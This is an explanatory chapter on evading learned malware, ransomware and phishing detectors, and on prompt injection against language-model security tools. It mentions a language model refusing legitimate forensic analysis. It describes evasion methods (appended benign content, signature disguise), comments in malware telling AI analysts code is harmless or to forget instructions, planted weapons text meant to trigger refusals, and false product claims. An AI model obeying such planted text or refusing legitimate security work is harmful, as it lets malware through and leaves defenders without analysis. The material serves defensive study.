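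## How can malware evade a learned detector and still run?

Malware authors can alter a file heavily because hardly anyone looks inside it, but their changes must not break the program. Unlike a misspelt insult, which a reader can still understand, a program may fail to start because of one wrong byte in the wrong place.

### How a detector reads a file

A static detector examines a file without running it. Some work directly from the raw bytes, while others use properties that a separate program extracts, such as the file's size or the Windows functions it calls. A behavioural detector records what a program does while it runs, on the user's computer or in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing suspicious files. Antivirus companies usually start with static detection because it is faster and never lets the suspicious program run.

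In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020) attacked one static detector of each type. MalConv, a neural network, took the first megabyte of a program and turned each byte into eight numbers, which its later layers combined. It had to learn from examples which bytes were instructions and which were text. The other detector, built from decision trees, used 2,381 features, including how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look and how many web addresses the file contains. On 15,000 malicious and 15,000 harmless programs, the decision trees caught 95% of the malware and MalConv caught 69%. Both wrongly flagged between 3% and 4% of the harmless programs, which is more than most users would accept.

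Behavioural detectors use different measurements. In *Evasive Ransomware Attacks Using Low-level Behavioral Adversarial Examples*, Hirano and Kobayashi (2025) studied a detector of ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The detector records 23 numbers about the computer's storage and memory ten times a second for 30 seconds. They include how fast data is being written to the disk and how random that data looks.

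### From numbers back to a working program

When an attacker calculates new pixel values for a picture, those values are the altered picture. For a program, the same calculation gives only a list of feature values the attacker wants. It might show that ransomware would get past the detector if its bytes looked less random and it no longer used the Windows function for writing files. But no formula turns those values back into a program, and ransomware has to write files to encrypt them.

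Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. The attacker can work out the ideal change in feature space, which consists of the detector's numbers, but must make the change in problem space, which consists of real files. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints that a real attack has to meet:

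- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain kinds of change. They may be able to add code to a program, for instance, but not safely remove any.
- **Preserved function.** The altered program must still do its job. No general method can prove that two programs always behave identically, so attackers have to test the result or keep to changes that cannot affect how the program runs.
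- **Plausibility.** The file should look genuine to an analyst who inspects it. A calculator app that asks for access to the camera, contacts and text messages would invite suspicion.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive any cleaning that takes place before the model receives the file. One earlier attack on Android detectors added permission requests that no code in the app used, and a simple check could find and remove them.

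A real change also tends to alter features that the attacker did not mean to touch. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the result as

features of the altered file = x + δ + η

where x stands for the original features, δ for the change the attacker wanted and η (eta) for the side effects. Suppose a linear detector gives a malicious app a score of +2.0 and blocks anything that scores 0 or more. The attacker wants to add a settings screen, a feature with a weight of −1.5. Working code for the screen also brings in a permission with a weight of +0.6 and a common library with a weight of −0.2. The score therefore falls to +0.9 instead of +0.5, and the attacker needs to add more code than the calculation suggested. Side effects can also help the attacker, but it is generally impossible to compute them exactly before building the file.

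An attack that works only on the features a detector computes from a file is weak evidence that the detector is vulnerable. Many published attacks on malware detectors never produce a working file. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some permissible change to the features would fool the model. Such a change guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can set every feature freely, as they can with pixels.

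To show that an attack could meet all four constraints, the team built one against DREBIN, a linear detector of Android malware. DREBIN records whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses and other components. The attack copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and ensured that the added code never ran. To keep the altered apps plausible, each piece could add at most one permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

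The researchers used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. The code-editing software failed on some apps, but every altered app it managed to build got past both DREBIN and a hardened version of the detector. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. The researchers also checked that the altered apps would install and start, which rules out serious damage but does not test every function.

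### Why harmless additions work

Many program files contain or can hold free bytes, which anyone can change without affecting what the program does. Static detectors often include these bytes in their calculations. Suppose 60 kilobytes of a 100-kilobyte malicious program look like encrypted data, and the detector treats a high proportion of such data as a warning sign. If the attacker adds 300 kilobytes of ordinary material from a harmless program, the proportion falls from 60% to 15%, and the malicious code is unchanged and runs as before.

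Added material can also supply positive evidence of harmlessness, like the innocent words in a spam message. (Some researchers have designed detectors whose score cannot fall when someone adds content.)

#### The Cylance case

In July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed that this weakness affected CylancePROTECT, a leading commercial product that used a neural network to classify program files. As SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution by masking malware* reports, Skylight's researchers added pieces of text from the main program file of a popular video game to the end of 384 malware files. The product missed almost 90% of the altered files. It also missed all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 when they were altered in the same way.

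Cylance's scores ran from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless. A malicious version of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, went from −852 to +999. According to SC Media, the model was biased towards the game because Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to avoid false alarms. If so, an attempt to reduce false alarms had made the model miss malware.

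BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, disputed the scale of the problem. It denied that Skylight had found a "universal bypass" and said the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, gave a reported success rate of about 85% and a rate of 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even at the lower rate, an attacker would need only about two attempts on average. CERT/CC concluded that unsophisticated attackers could use the method without rewriting their malware.

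Cylance released a fix within three days. The fix added tamper checks to the software that extracts the features, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry said in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) that it had asked the testing organisation SE Labs to examine the updated product.

CERT/CC expected the fix to stop the specific additions that Skylight had used, but thought attackers could "almost certainly" still tamper with the remaining features enough to evade the detector. It based this judgement on attacks against similar neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition. It said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files limits attackers more than they are limited in those fields.

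#### GAMMA

Skylight's additions exploited a peculiarity of one product. Demetrio and colleagues' method, GAMMA, searches automatically for material that will help a given file past a given detector. It looks for the lowest value of

F(s) = f(x ⊕ s) + λ · C(s)

Here x is the malware file, s sets how much to take from each of 75 sections of harmless programs, and x ⊕ s is the file with that material added. f is the detector's score for the new file, where a higher score means more malicious, and C is the number of bytes added. The constant λ (lambda) sets how heavily the search penalises each extra byte. The search needs only the detector's output, and because the added material never runs, the attacker doesn't need to test the program after every change.

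Demetrio and colleagues tested the method on 500 malware samples. The table shows the results when the method added the material as new file sections and could make about 500 queries.

| Penalty on added bytes | Decision trees: still detected | Decision trees: average added | MalConv: still detected | MalConv: average added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 57% | 356 KB | 39% | 359 KB |
| Medium | 22% | 643 KB | 10% | 487 KB |
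| Low | 14% | 1,227 KB | 4% | 935 KB |

Adding random bytes had little effect on either detector, so the content of the additions mattered as well as their size. Hiding the detector's score gave little protection. When the search received only a "malicious" or "harmless" verdict, detection still fell to 21% for the decision trees and 4% for MalConv.

The team also tested packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that it unpacks itself when run. Malware authors have long used packing to hide code from analysts. Both detectors rated programs as more likely to be malicious after a common tool packed them, even when the programs were harmless. Demetrio and colleagues think this is because the training data contained many packed malware files and few packed harmless ones. A packer absent from the training data might work better for the attacker.

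### Tests on antivirus products

Commercial products are harder to study because their makers do not publish how they work. Demetrio and colleagues used VirusTotal, a service that checks each file with about 70 antivirus products, to test whether files made to fool the decision trees would also fool other detectors. On average, 46.6 products detected each of the 200 original malware files, and 34.5 detected each altered version. The effect varied widely between products. One leading product's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 30.5%, while another's fell only from 83.5% to 73.0%.

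Adding 50 kilobytes of random data, instead of material chosen by GAMMA, reduced the average to 40.8, almost half the drop that the full attack caused. For one product, random data reduced detection from 85% to 46%, and GAMMA reduced it only slightly more, to 43.5%. Some products evidently fail when a file changes in any way.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, found a different weakness when they tested the static scanning of ten commercial products and one open-source product, ClamAV. Such products typically combine several methods, including signatures, which are patterns associated with known malware. The team submitted altered copies of malware files to find out which bytes each verdict depended on. In 93% of the samples, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 points in the file. ClamAV's signatures are public, so the team compared them with the bytes it had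 identified. The two overlapped in 97% of the files where the team could locate the signatures.

The researchers then trained a model for each product to predict the decisive regions of new files. They disguised those regions so that the program could restore them when it ran, and compared the results with those of GAMMA and another general method, MalGuise. All three methods used the trained models for guidance instead of querying the products directly.

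| Method | Average evasion rate | Average size of change, relative to the file | Still worked, in a separate test of 48 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | 9.4% | 345% | 91.7% |
| MalGuise | 20.9% | 11.3% | 81.3% |
| Disguising the predicted regions | 83.8% | 3.2% | 91.7% |

GAMMA probably did so badly because adding harmless material leaves a signature intact. Enough of this material can mislead a learned model that scores the whole file, but a scanner that searches for a fixed pattern will still find the pattern. Changing a few bytes of the pattern can defeat the scanner but does little to mislead the learned model. The 83.8% therefore seems to reflect how much the products' static scans depend on fixed patterns, and is only indirect evidence about learned detectors.

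The rate may also overstate the practical danger. The study concentrated on samples with few decisive points, which are easier to disguise. Four of the 48 files in the separate test stopped working, so some of the successful evasions may have been broken programs. A file that passes the static scan may still trigger an alarm when it runs or when the product checks it against information in the cloud.

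Product updates were slow to remove the weakness. When Yang and colleagues retested the altered files on seven of the products after seven months, the average evasion rate had fallen by only about 7 percentage points. The largest fall was 16 points.

Attackers could use the same knowledge to make a product block legitimate software, much as altered photographs could produce false matches in Apple's NeuralHash. When the team inserted predicted regions into harmless programs, nine of the 11 products flagged them, with an average false positive rate of 81% across those nine. The insertions made up less than 1% of each file.

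### Why behaviour is harder to disguise

Since material that never runs has no effect on a behavioural detector, the attacker has to change what the malware does, and that may make it slower or less harmful. Hirano and Kobayashi describe the attacker's problem as finding the version of the source code, S, that gets past the detector with the lowest value of

α · F(S) + β · P(S, V)

where F measures the functions the malware loses, P measures the speed it loses and V is the computer it runs on. The attacker sets α and β according to how much each loss matters. The computer appears in the formula because the same program can produce different measurements on a faster processor or disk. A disguise that works on the attacker's own machine may therefore fail on the victim's.

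The researchers modified leaked source code from Conti, a family of ransomware, to make 24 versions that differed in how quickly and thoroughly they encrypted files. They tested each version against detectors trained on six ransomware families and six ordinary activities, such as using Firefox or compressing files. The detection rate ranged from 64% to 98%, depending on the version.

Some measurements, such as how fast the program read from the disk, were easy to change, but others hardly varied. The randomness of the written data stayed much the same in all 24 versions because encrypted data looks random however slowly the program writes it. Slowing the program down didn't reliably help it evade detection either. The detectors caught at least 84% of runs for every version with the longest delay.

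Hirano and Kobayashi consider a detection rate of 64% too high for a dependable attack. A defender might find it less reassuring, since more than a third of runs went undetected. The test probably understates what a determined attacker could do, because the researchers tried a fixed set of versions and did not use the detector's output to search for better ones. But it covered only one ransomware family on one type of computer, and a disguise might work less well with other ransomware or on other computers.

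Attackers can also evade behavioural detectors without such careful changes. Pierazzi and colleagues discuss an attack on detectors that analyse the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system. The attack inserted requests that had no real effect, such as reading zero bytes from a file. A defender who knows about this can filter out those requests before the model receives the sequence. Much malware can also recognise a sandbox and delay its activity there, so the detector has nothing harmful to record. Monitoring the program on the user's computer avoids that problem, but ransomware may encrypt many files during the 30 seconds that Hirano and Kobayashi's detector needs.

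### Evasion and ordinary change

A detector can become less accurate even if nobody tries to fool it. Malware authors write new programs and ordinary software changes, so files gradually become less like the training examples, which researchers call concept drift. If a detector caught 95% of malware last year and catches 80% now, those figures alone are not enough to tell whether attackers have disguised old programs or written new ones unlike those in the training data.

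A controlled test can separate evasion from drift. Researchers measure evasion by giving the same detector a file before and after altering it, and drift by giving it newer malware not altered for the test. To measure evasion alone, Pierazzi and colleagues divided their apps at random between training and testing, so that both groups contained old and new apps. Drift therefore could not account for the attack's success, although a random split tends to exaggerate how well a detector will cope with future malware.

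In everyday use, deliberate evasion is harder to separate from drift, the ordinary change in software over time. A malware author may switch to a new packer to get past a detector, or because the new one makes smaller files. Pierazzi and colleagues wrote that the relationship between evasion and drift was still unknown. They also cited research in which DREBIN, with frequent retraining, performed as well as the best Android detectors. Retraining is a good remedy for drift, but an attacker who can study the retrained detector can look for a new way to evade it.

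## What changes when the security tool is a language model?

A malicious file can contain text falsely claiming that it is harmless. Most malware detectors turn the file into numbers and process that text like any other bytes. A language model processes it as language, so the claim may affect the verdict. Security companies now use language models to explain suspicious files and judge emails. For example, VirusTotal's Code Insight summarises what a piece of code appears to do, and Microsoft offers AI file analysis in Defender.

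In a typical system, a program extracts readable material from the file, such as comments, names and lists of Windows functions. It combines this with the security team's instructions and sends everything to the model. The model cannot reliably distinguish the team's instructions from text an attacker wrote, so if the file contains text that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker's text arrives inside material the model is asked to examine.

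A spam filter that misses "V1agra" has failed to recognise a word. A language model can recognise every suspicious function in a program and still call the program harmless, because it followed an order in the file or accepted a false explanation. It may also refuse to continue, which leaves no verdict at all. (Companies put filters around chatbots to block harmful requests, and people evade those with many of the methods already described, such as misspelling and rewording.)

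### Malware that addresses AI analysts

In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) describes four malware families that carry text addressed to AI analysts. His team at Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied 84 samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A two-line comment at the top describes it to AI systems as a harmless prime number generator. The script contains no code for generating primes, and the comment has no effect when the script runs.

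Over the next 15 months, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts from at least four separate actors. Another text came from a named instructor in red teaming, which means attacking an organisation at its request to test its defences. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), the instructor's text appeared in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use by attackers.

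Attackers can copy such a comment with almost no effort, even if it seldom works. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Talos's test runs, and Fetterman calls the effect inconsistent. That figure covers only the most successful texts under test conditions and doesn't measure how often malware gets past products in use. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early, crude attempt, an apparently unfinished piece of malware containing instructions for AI systems to forget their previous instructions and report that they had found nothing. It failed against both OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1.

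Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, tested the effect of such comments after finding a script with thousands of lines of them in several languages. Its *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes how researchers inserted false assurances of safety into 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, then submitted different versions to seven unnamed models in 18,400 requests. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the original scripts but only 67% when each contained 20 comments. With 1,000 comments, most models' detection rates rose again, and another cheap model flagged 91%.

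The seven models' average detection rate fell from 67.3% to 53.3% when the comments made up less than 1% of the file, and rose to 99% when they made up more than a quarter. File size may explain much of this difference, which Cloudflare attributes to the proportion of comments. The same comments make up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models did badly on large files with or without comments. They detected nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes.

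The large scripts consisted mostly of harmless code from widely used software libraries. Some were too long for the model to process at once, and in other cases the model had the whole script but still missed the few malicious lines. An attacker can therefore hide malicious code from a language model by adding harmless material, as with the static detectors, and doesn't need to include any text addressed to the model.

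### Text meant to cause a refusal

Language models usually refuse to help with certain subjects, such as weapons of mass destruction. In August 2026, the security company ESET reported an attempt to exploit this, which it named GuardBreaker. A script that downloads further malware contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon in one of its comments. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), the aim was to make an AI scanner stop before it reached the malicious code. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually targets transport and energy organisations.

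The group had used the script against a target in Ukraine. The comment is good evidence that the group expected to face an AI scanner, but not that any scanner failed. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes similar text at the start of a piece of spyware. Such text could make a model refuse or reach a hasty verdict if a poorly designed system sends it the beginning of a file without marking that content as untrusted. It would not stop conventional tools that search the file for known patterns or monitor what the program does.

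Refusals have already hindered real security work. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that when attackers broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud-based language model delayed the response by refusing to analyse the forensic data. Evidence from an attack can apparently trigger a refusal.

### Hidden padding in phishing mail

Most email attacks aimed at AI tools contain no instructions to the tool. Bertiger and Wescott, in *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, describe two examples found by their employer, the email-security company Sublime Security. One was a fake cloud-storage warning with the text of a genuine Adidas newsletter hidden in zero-size letters. The other imitated a health-insurance announcement and contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background.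 The senders presumably hoped that an AI tool would give the harmless text enough weight to let the message through.

Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but it is closer to the old method of adding innocent words. Unlike a naive Bayes filter, a language model does not give each word a fixed weight, and it can detect that a romance novel is unrelated to health insurance. Sublime's AI analyst did so and flagged the story as a sign of evasion.

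Sublime flagged both messages. Wescott told IT Brew in May 2026 that the company had not seen the method work, although it had found a few dozen distinct cases in one week. But a security company can only describe the messages it notices, so successful attacks would probably be missing from its examples.

Explicit instructions made up less than 1% of the prompt injection that Sublime saw. In June, Sublime's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) described a phishing campaign that came closer to using them. The emails contained text disguised as a browser's record of open tabs. Part of it imitated an AI assistant's own notes, perhaps so that a model would mistake the text for its own reasoning. Sublime flagged these emails too, partly because of the hidden text.

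Hidden padding is much more common. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) counts more than a million attacks in one campaign between April and mid-July, most likely because the padding is so easy to add. The company thinks senders are increasingly targeting language models, but this is hard to confirm because the same padding can also mislead older filters. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* describes emails in which hidden text confused the software that identifies a message's language.

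### When the model accepts a false explanation

A false explanation can mislead a language model even when a direct order does not. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 50 malicious Windows programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 35 of the original files malicious. The team then added text that presented each program as part of a genuine security product, without changing what the program did, and Gemini rated 30 of those 35 harmless. When the team instead added a plain order to ignore the evidence, Gemini rated none of them harmless.

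The explanation was plausible because security software does many of the same things as malware, such as monitoring other programs and recording the screen. The researchers also tried the attack on 40 malicious Linux programs, many of which resembled malware for hijacking internet-connected devices. The claim that these were security products was less convincing, and the attack had less effect.

| Model | Windows: rated harmless | Windows: rated anything but malicious | Linux: rated harmless | Linux: rated anything but malicious |
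|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 88.6% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0% | 71.4% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 42.9% | 0% | 7.5% |

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never rated an altered program harmless, but they often rated one "suspicious" instead of "malicious". That can still help an attacker, because analysts usually deal with the most serious alerts first. The Windows figures for these two models may exaggerate the effect, because the study counted downgrades from Gemini's original verdicts, and GPT or Claude may have rated some of the original programs only suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the oldest of the three models, so its poor result may not apply to newer ones.

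Choi and colleagues also ran the Windows programs through Microsoft's conventional antivirus scanner, Windows Defender. It detected 39 of the 50 originals but missed ten of those 39 after the change. Defender does not interpret explanations, but the added material altered features that its rules depend on. On these files, Defender detected slightly more of the original malware than Gemini did, and the attack reduced its detections far less. Every program in the test was malicious, so the test did not compare the tools' false alarm rates.

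### Language models and ordinary classifiers compared

For phishing, researchers have also measured false alarms. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) tested three models whose makers have since released newer ones. To test rewording, they had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails in more professional language. Each model had detected nearly all of the originals. They then added six kinds of order or false assurance to the reworded emails.

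| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails | 95% | 94% | 88% |
| Legitimate English emails wrongly flagged | 10.0% | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| The same emails in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi: wrongly flagged, on average | 13.7% | 24.1% | 43.3% |
| Reworded phishing missed | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Reworded phishing with added orders or assurances missed | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

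Grok-3 caught every reworded email, but it also flagged almost a quarter of the legitimate English ones. GPT-4o and Claude missed fewer emails with the added orders than without them. They may have treated a crude order as a sign of phishing, much as the models in Cloudflare's test treated too many comments as a warning sign. The rewording was a mild attack, because GPT-4o reworded the emails without using the detectors' answers to improve them.

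Even Claude's false positive rate of 2.4% would be too high for a filter that judges all incoming mail. In the earlier example, it would increase the mail service's false alarms from 990 a day to about 24,000.

Hasan and colleagues did not test a conventional filter on the same emails. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (Thapa, Chahal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of detector on older collections of spam and legitimate mail. The best of five small language models reached 81% accuracy, while ordinary classifiers and small neural networks reached 95–98.8%. About 16% of the emails flagged by the best language model were legitimate, compared with 1.4% for a classifier built from decision trees. The language model also sometimes failed to give a valid answer, and counting those failures as errors lowered its accuracy to 71%.

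The classifiers had an advantage in this comparison because they had trained on emails from the same collections as the test emails. The language models had not, and they were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models matched or beat language classifiers trained for the task. Speed is a more lasting difference. The language models that Thapa and colleagues tested took hours to do work that the classifiers finished in seconds.

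Language models may cope better with rewording than ordinary classifiers do. Thapa and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Afane and others, in which a language model rewrote phishing emails after seeing a few examples. The rewriting reduced GPT-4's detection accuracy by 4.2 percentage points and that of three ordinary classifiers by between 6.5 and 9 points. This fits with how the detectors work, since rewording removes familiar words but leaves the request for a password. But the advantage was modest, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

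Malware analysis takes even longer. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a group of AI agents spent 46 minutes on one modest, poorly protected sample. That may be acceptable for a file that would otherwise take an expert hours, but it is too slow to run on every file on a computer.

### Treating the content as evidence

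Fetterman mainly advises treating text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. Telling the model to do this helps, but not enough. Choi and colleagues warned Gemini that an attacker might control the names and text in a file, and told it to check any claim a file made about itself. Gemini then rated 15 of 35 malicious programs harmless (42.9%), down from 29.

They therefore recommend that ordinary software check such claims before the model sees them. Many Windows programs carry a digital signature, which software can verify mathematically. If a file contains a claim that it comes from a security company but has no valid signature from that company, the model should receive both the claim and the result of the signature check. The team did not test a complete system like this.

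Cloudflare recommends removing comments from scripts before analysis, since they do not affect what the code does. As with invisible characters in email, the system should record what it removes, because a message to AI analysts is a warning sign. Fetterman points out that such a message must be readable to affect the model, so other software can search for it too. Developers can also train a separate model to detect malicious instructions. A search for instructions may still miss a false product description, because genuine software also contains product descriptions.

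Tools that do not follow instructions, such as pattern searches and behavioural detectors, provide a further check. Instructions in a comment cannot direct them, and text about weapons cannot trigger a refusal, although other changes may evade them. ESET's head of AI, Juraj Janosik, told Help Net Security that some of these tools may also be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

A system also needs a rule for when the model gives no usable verdict. In Cloudflare's test, two of the more advanced models sometimes refused or returned garbled text when a script contained 1,000 or more comments. If a system blocks a file only when the model answers "malicious", it will let through any file the model refuses to judge. When the model refuses, gives a garbled answer or cannot read the whole file, the system should hold the file until another tool or a person has examined it. An attacker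 could cause refusals on purpose to create a backlog, so people should not have to review every one by hand.

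## Do real attackers use these methods?

Real attackers do alter inputs to get past learned filters. Advertisers on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo blurred and tilted their pictures, and the senders in Microsoft's 2026 case hid invisible characters in millions of emails. It is less clear whether attackers calculate their changes, as much of the research assumes. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) reports that researchers wrote more than 2,300 papers on attacks against learned models in the six years to early 2021. In one survey, however, almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models.

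In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that attackers mostly guess, using simple tricks. Several of the researchers worked for companies that run learned filters, including Meta and Norton. The team reviewed 88 papers on the subject from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63% used images as test data, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion.

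They then looked for real cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning" among more than 1,600 reports, so they asked a security company for its phishing detector's records.

### How a detector recognises a phishing page

A phishing page imitates a trusted company's website, usually to steal passwords. Browsers block addresses known to be malicious, but they cannot catch a new page this way. Some detectors therefore compare the page's appearance with a collection of pages from well-known brands. As Liu, Lin and colleagues explain, the detector raises an alert if a page looks like one of these but its domain does not belong to the brand. Other detectors compare only the logo. The collection can be fairly small, because phishers commonly imitate only about 200 brands, according to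 *Attacking logo-based phishing detectors with adversarial perturbations* (2023).

If the detector cannot identify the brand a page imitates, it cannot compare the page's domain with the brand's real one. The phisher therefore wants a page whose brand victims still recognise but the detector does not.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that calculates a confidence score for each brand a page might be imitating. The detector compares the highest score with two thresholds. It treats the page as phishing if the score is above the upper threshold, and as harmless if the score is below the lower one, since the page may belong to a company outside the detector's set of brands. Pages scoring between the two go into a queue for staff to check, and users can still open them.

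### The pages that confused a commercial detector

The detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied also sent uncertain cases to staff. It combined several image classifiers for tasks such as identifying logos and finding login forms. The team considered only the 40 domains that phishers imitated most often. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and classed 9,174 of them as uncertain.

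Two of the researchers went through the screenshots and asked whether each could be an adversarial example. They stopped when they had found 100, after looking at about 4,600. The others just looked unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo. The 100 pages contained these changes:

| Change | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
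| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms, or a grid of forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Part of the page masked | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several changes. Many of the changes interfere with text recognition, a tactic phishers have used for decades. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) also examined detectors' failures on real phishing pages and identified 13 kinds of manipulation. One page, for instance, showed Facebook's name in capitals and a different font.

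These pages are good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but the method could easily have missed calculated ones. The researchers chose the pages by eye, and a faint perturbation might not be visible in a screenshot. They also looked only at pages with uncertain scores from the detector, so they would have missed any attack that worked well enough to get a page confidently rated harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove attackers don't calculate gradients.

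Not all 9,174 pages evaded the detector. Draganovic and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier study, mention "over 9k" evasions in a month, but most of the pages reviewed in that study showed no sign of deliberate disguise.

### Laboratory attacks and human viewers

Calculated attacks on phishing detectors work in the laboratory. *Attacking logo-based phishing detectors with adversarial perturbations* tested calculated changes to logos on three deep-learning models. Draganovic and colleagues mention an attack of this kind that got past logo detectors with imperceptible changes. Its designers also asked people how similar the altered logos were to the originals, but Draganovic and colleagues object that a logo is only a small part of a page, so the answers do not show whether the whole page would deceive anyone.

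Attacks have also worked on a detector in everyday use, an image classifier that Google had added to its Chrome browser. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* reports that altered pages could bypass it completely while remaining visually usable. In *From ML to LLM* (2024), phishing pages generated by a program called PhishOracle lowered several detectors' detection rates, and many of the pages also fooled people. A detector based on a language model that can also process images held up better, but some pages still got past it.

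Draganovic and colleagues asked the company whose detector they describe for screenshots of whole pages that phishers had made, and obtained hundreds. All came from the queue of uncertain cases, and the company's staff had confirmed that they were phishing. Most looked poorly made. The researchers showed a selection to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled almost everyone, including IT experts, while most people easily spotted others.

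A larger study, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), collected 7,050 responses. People recognised 51% of ordinary phishing pages and 62% of those altered to evade detectors. They recognised 85% of the pages to which researchers had added typing errors. Visible tricks therefore have a drawback for attackers, because they make some victims suspicious.

### Why attackers choose cheap methods

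An attacker who can accept that more viewers will notice something wrong has little reason to pay for a better method. Suppose a phisher puts up 100 pages, each of which would reach 100 people if it got past the detector. The detector stops 90 of them. At the recognition rates in the larger study, the other ten deceive 490 people. If blurring the logos gets 50 pages through, they deceive 1,900 people. If an invisible, calculated change gets 60 pages through, they deceive 2,940. The phisher could deceive as many by putting up 55 more pages with blurred logos, so calculating the change is worthwhile only if it costs less than those extra pages.

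In a 2022 online discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that calculating the change costs less than building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern. He also asked why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common types already got through.

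Large platforms also make query attacks difficult. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of protection against spam on Facebook. The first three look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour, and only the fourth classifies the content of a post. If an attacker sends thousands of altered posts to test the content classifier, the earlier layers may block them first. Facebook may also respond late or inconsistently, and a blocked user usually cannot tell which layer was responsible.

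*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. Outsiders cannot normally read such a detector's parameters or query it. The paper cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others, who noted that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector, but it does not report a new search for that evidence.

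The number of queries can be a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest, participants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed only 320 queries but did not finish until day 42. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth-place team used 9,982 queries, probably with a mostly automated method.

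The winners had planned to train a substitute model but dropped the idea because it would have taken too many queries, and the contest ranked teams partly on how many they used. They relied instead on their knowledge of how web pages work. The rules thus discouraged a method that a criminal might still find worthwhile.

### When calculation becomes the cheaper method

When a model is published, calculating an attack can be easier than the alternatives. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients to cause harm, but they describe a system that an attacker would have good reason to attack this way.

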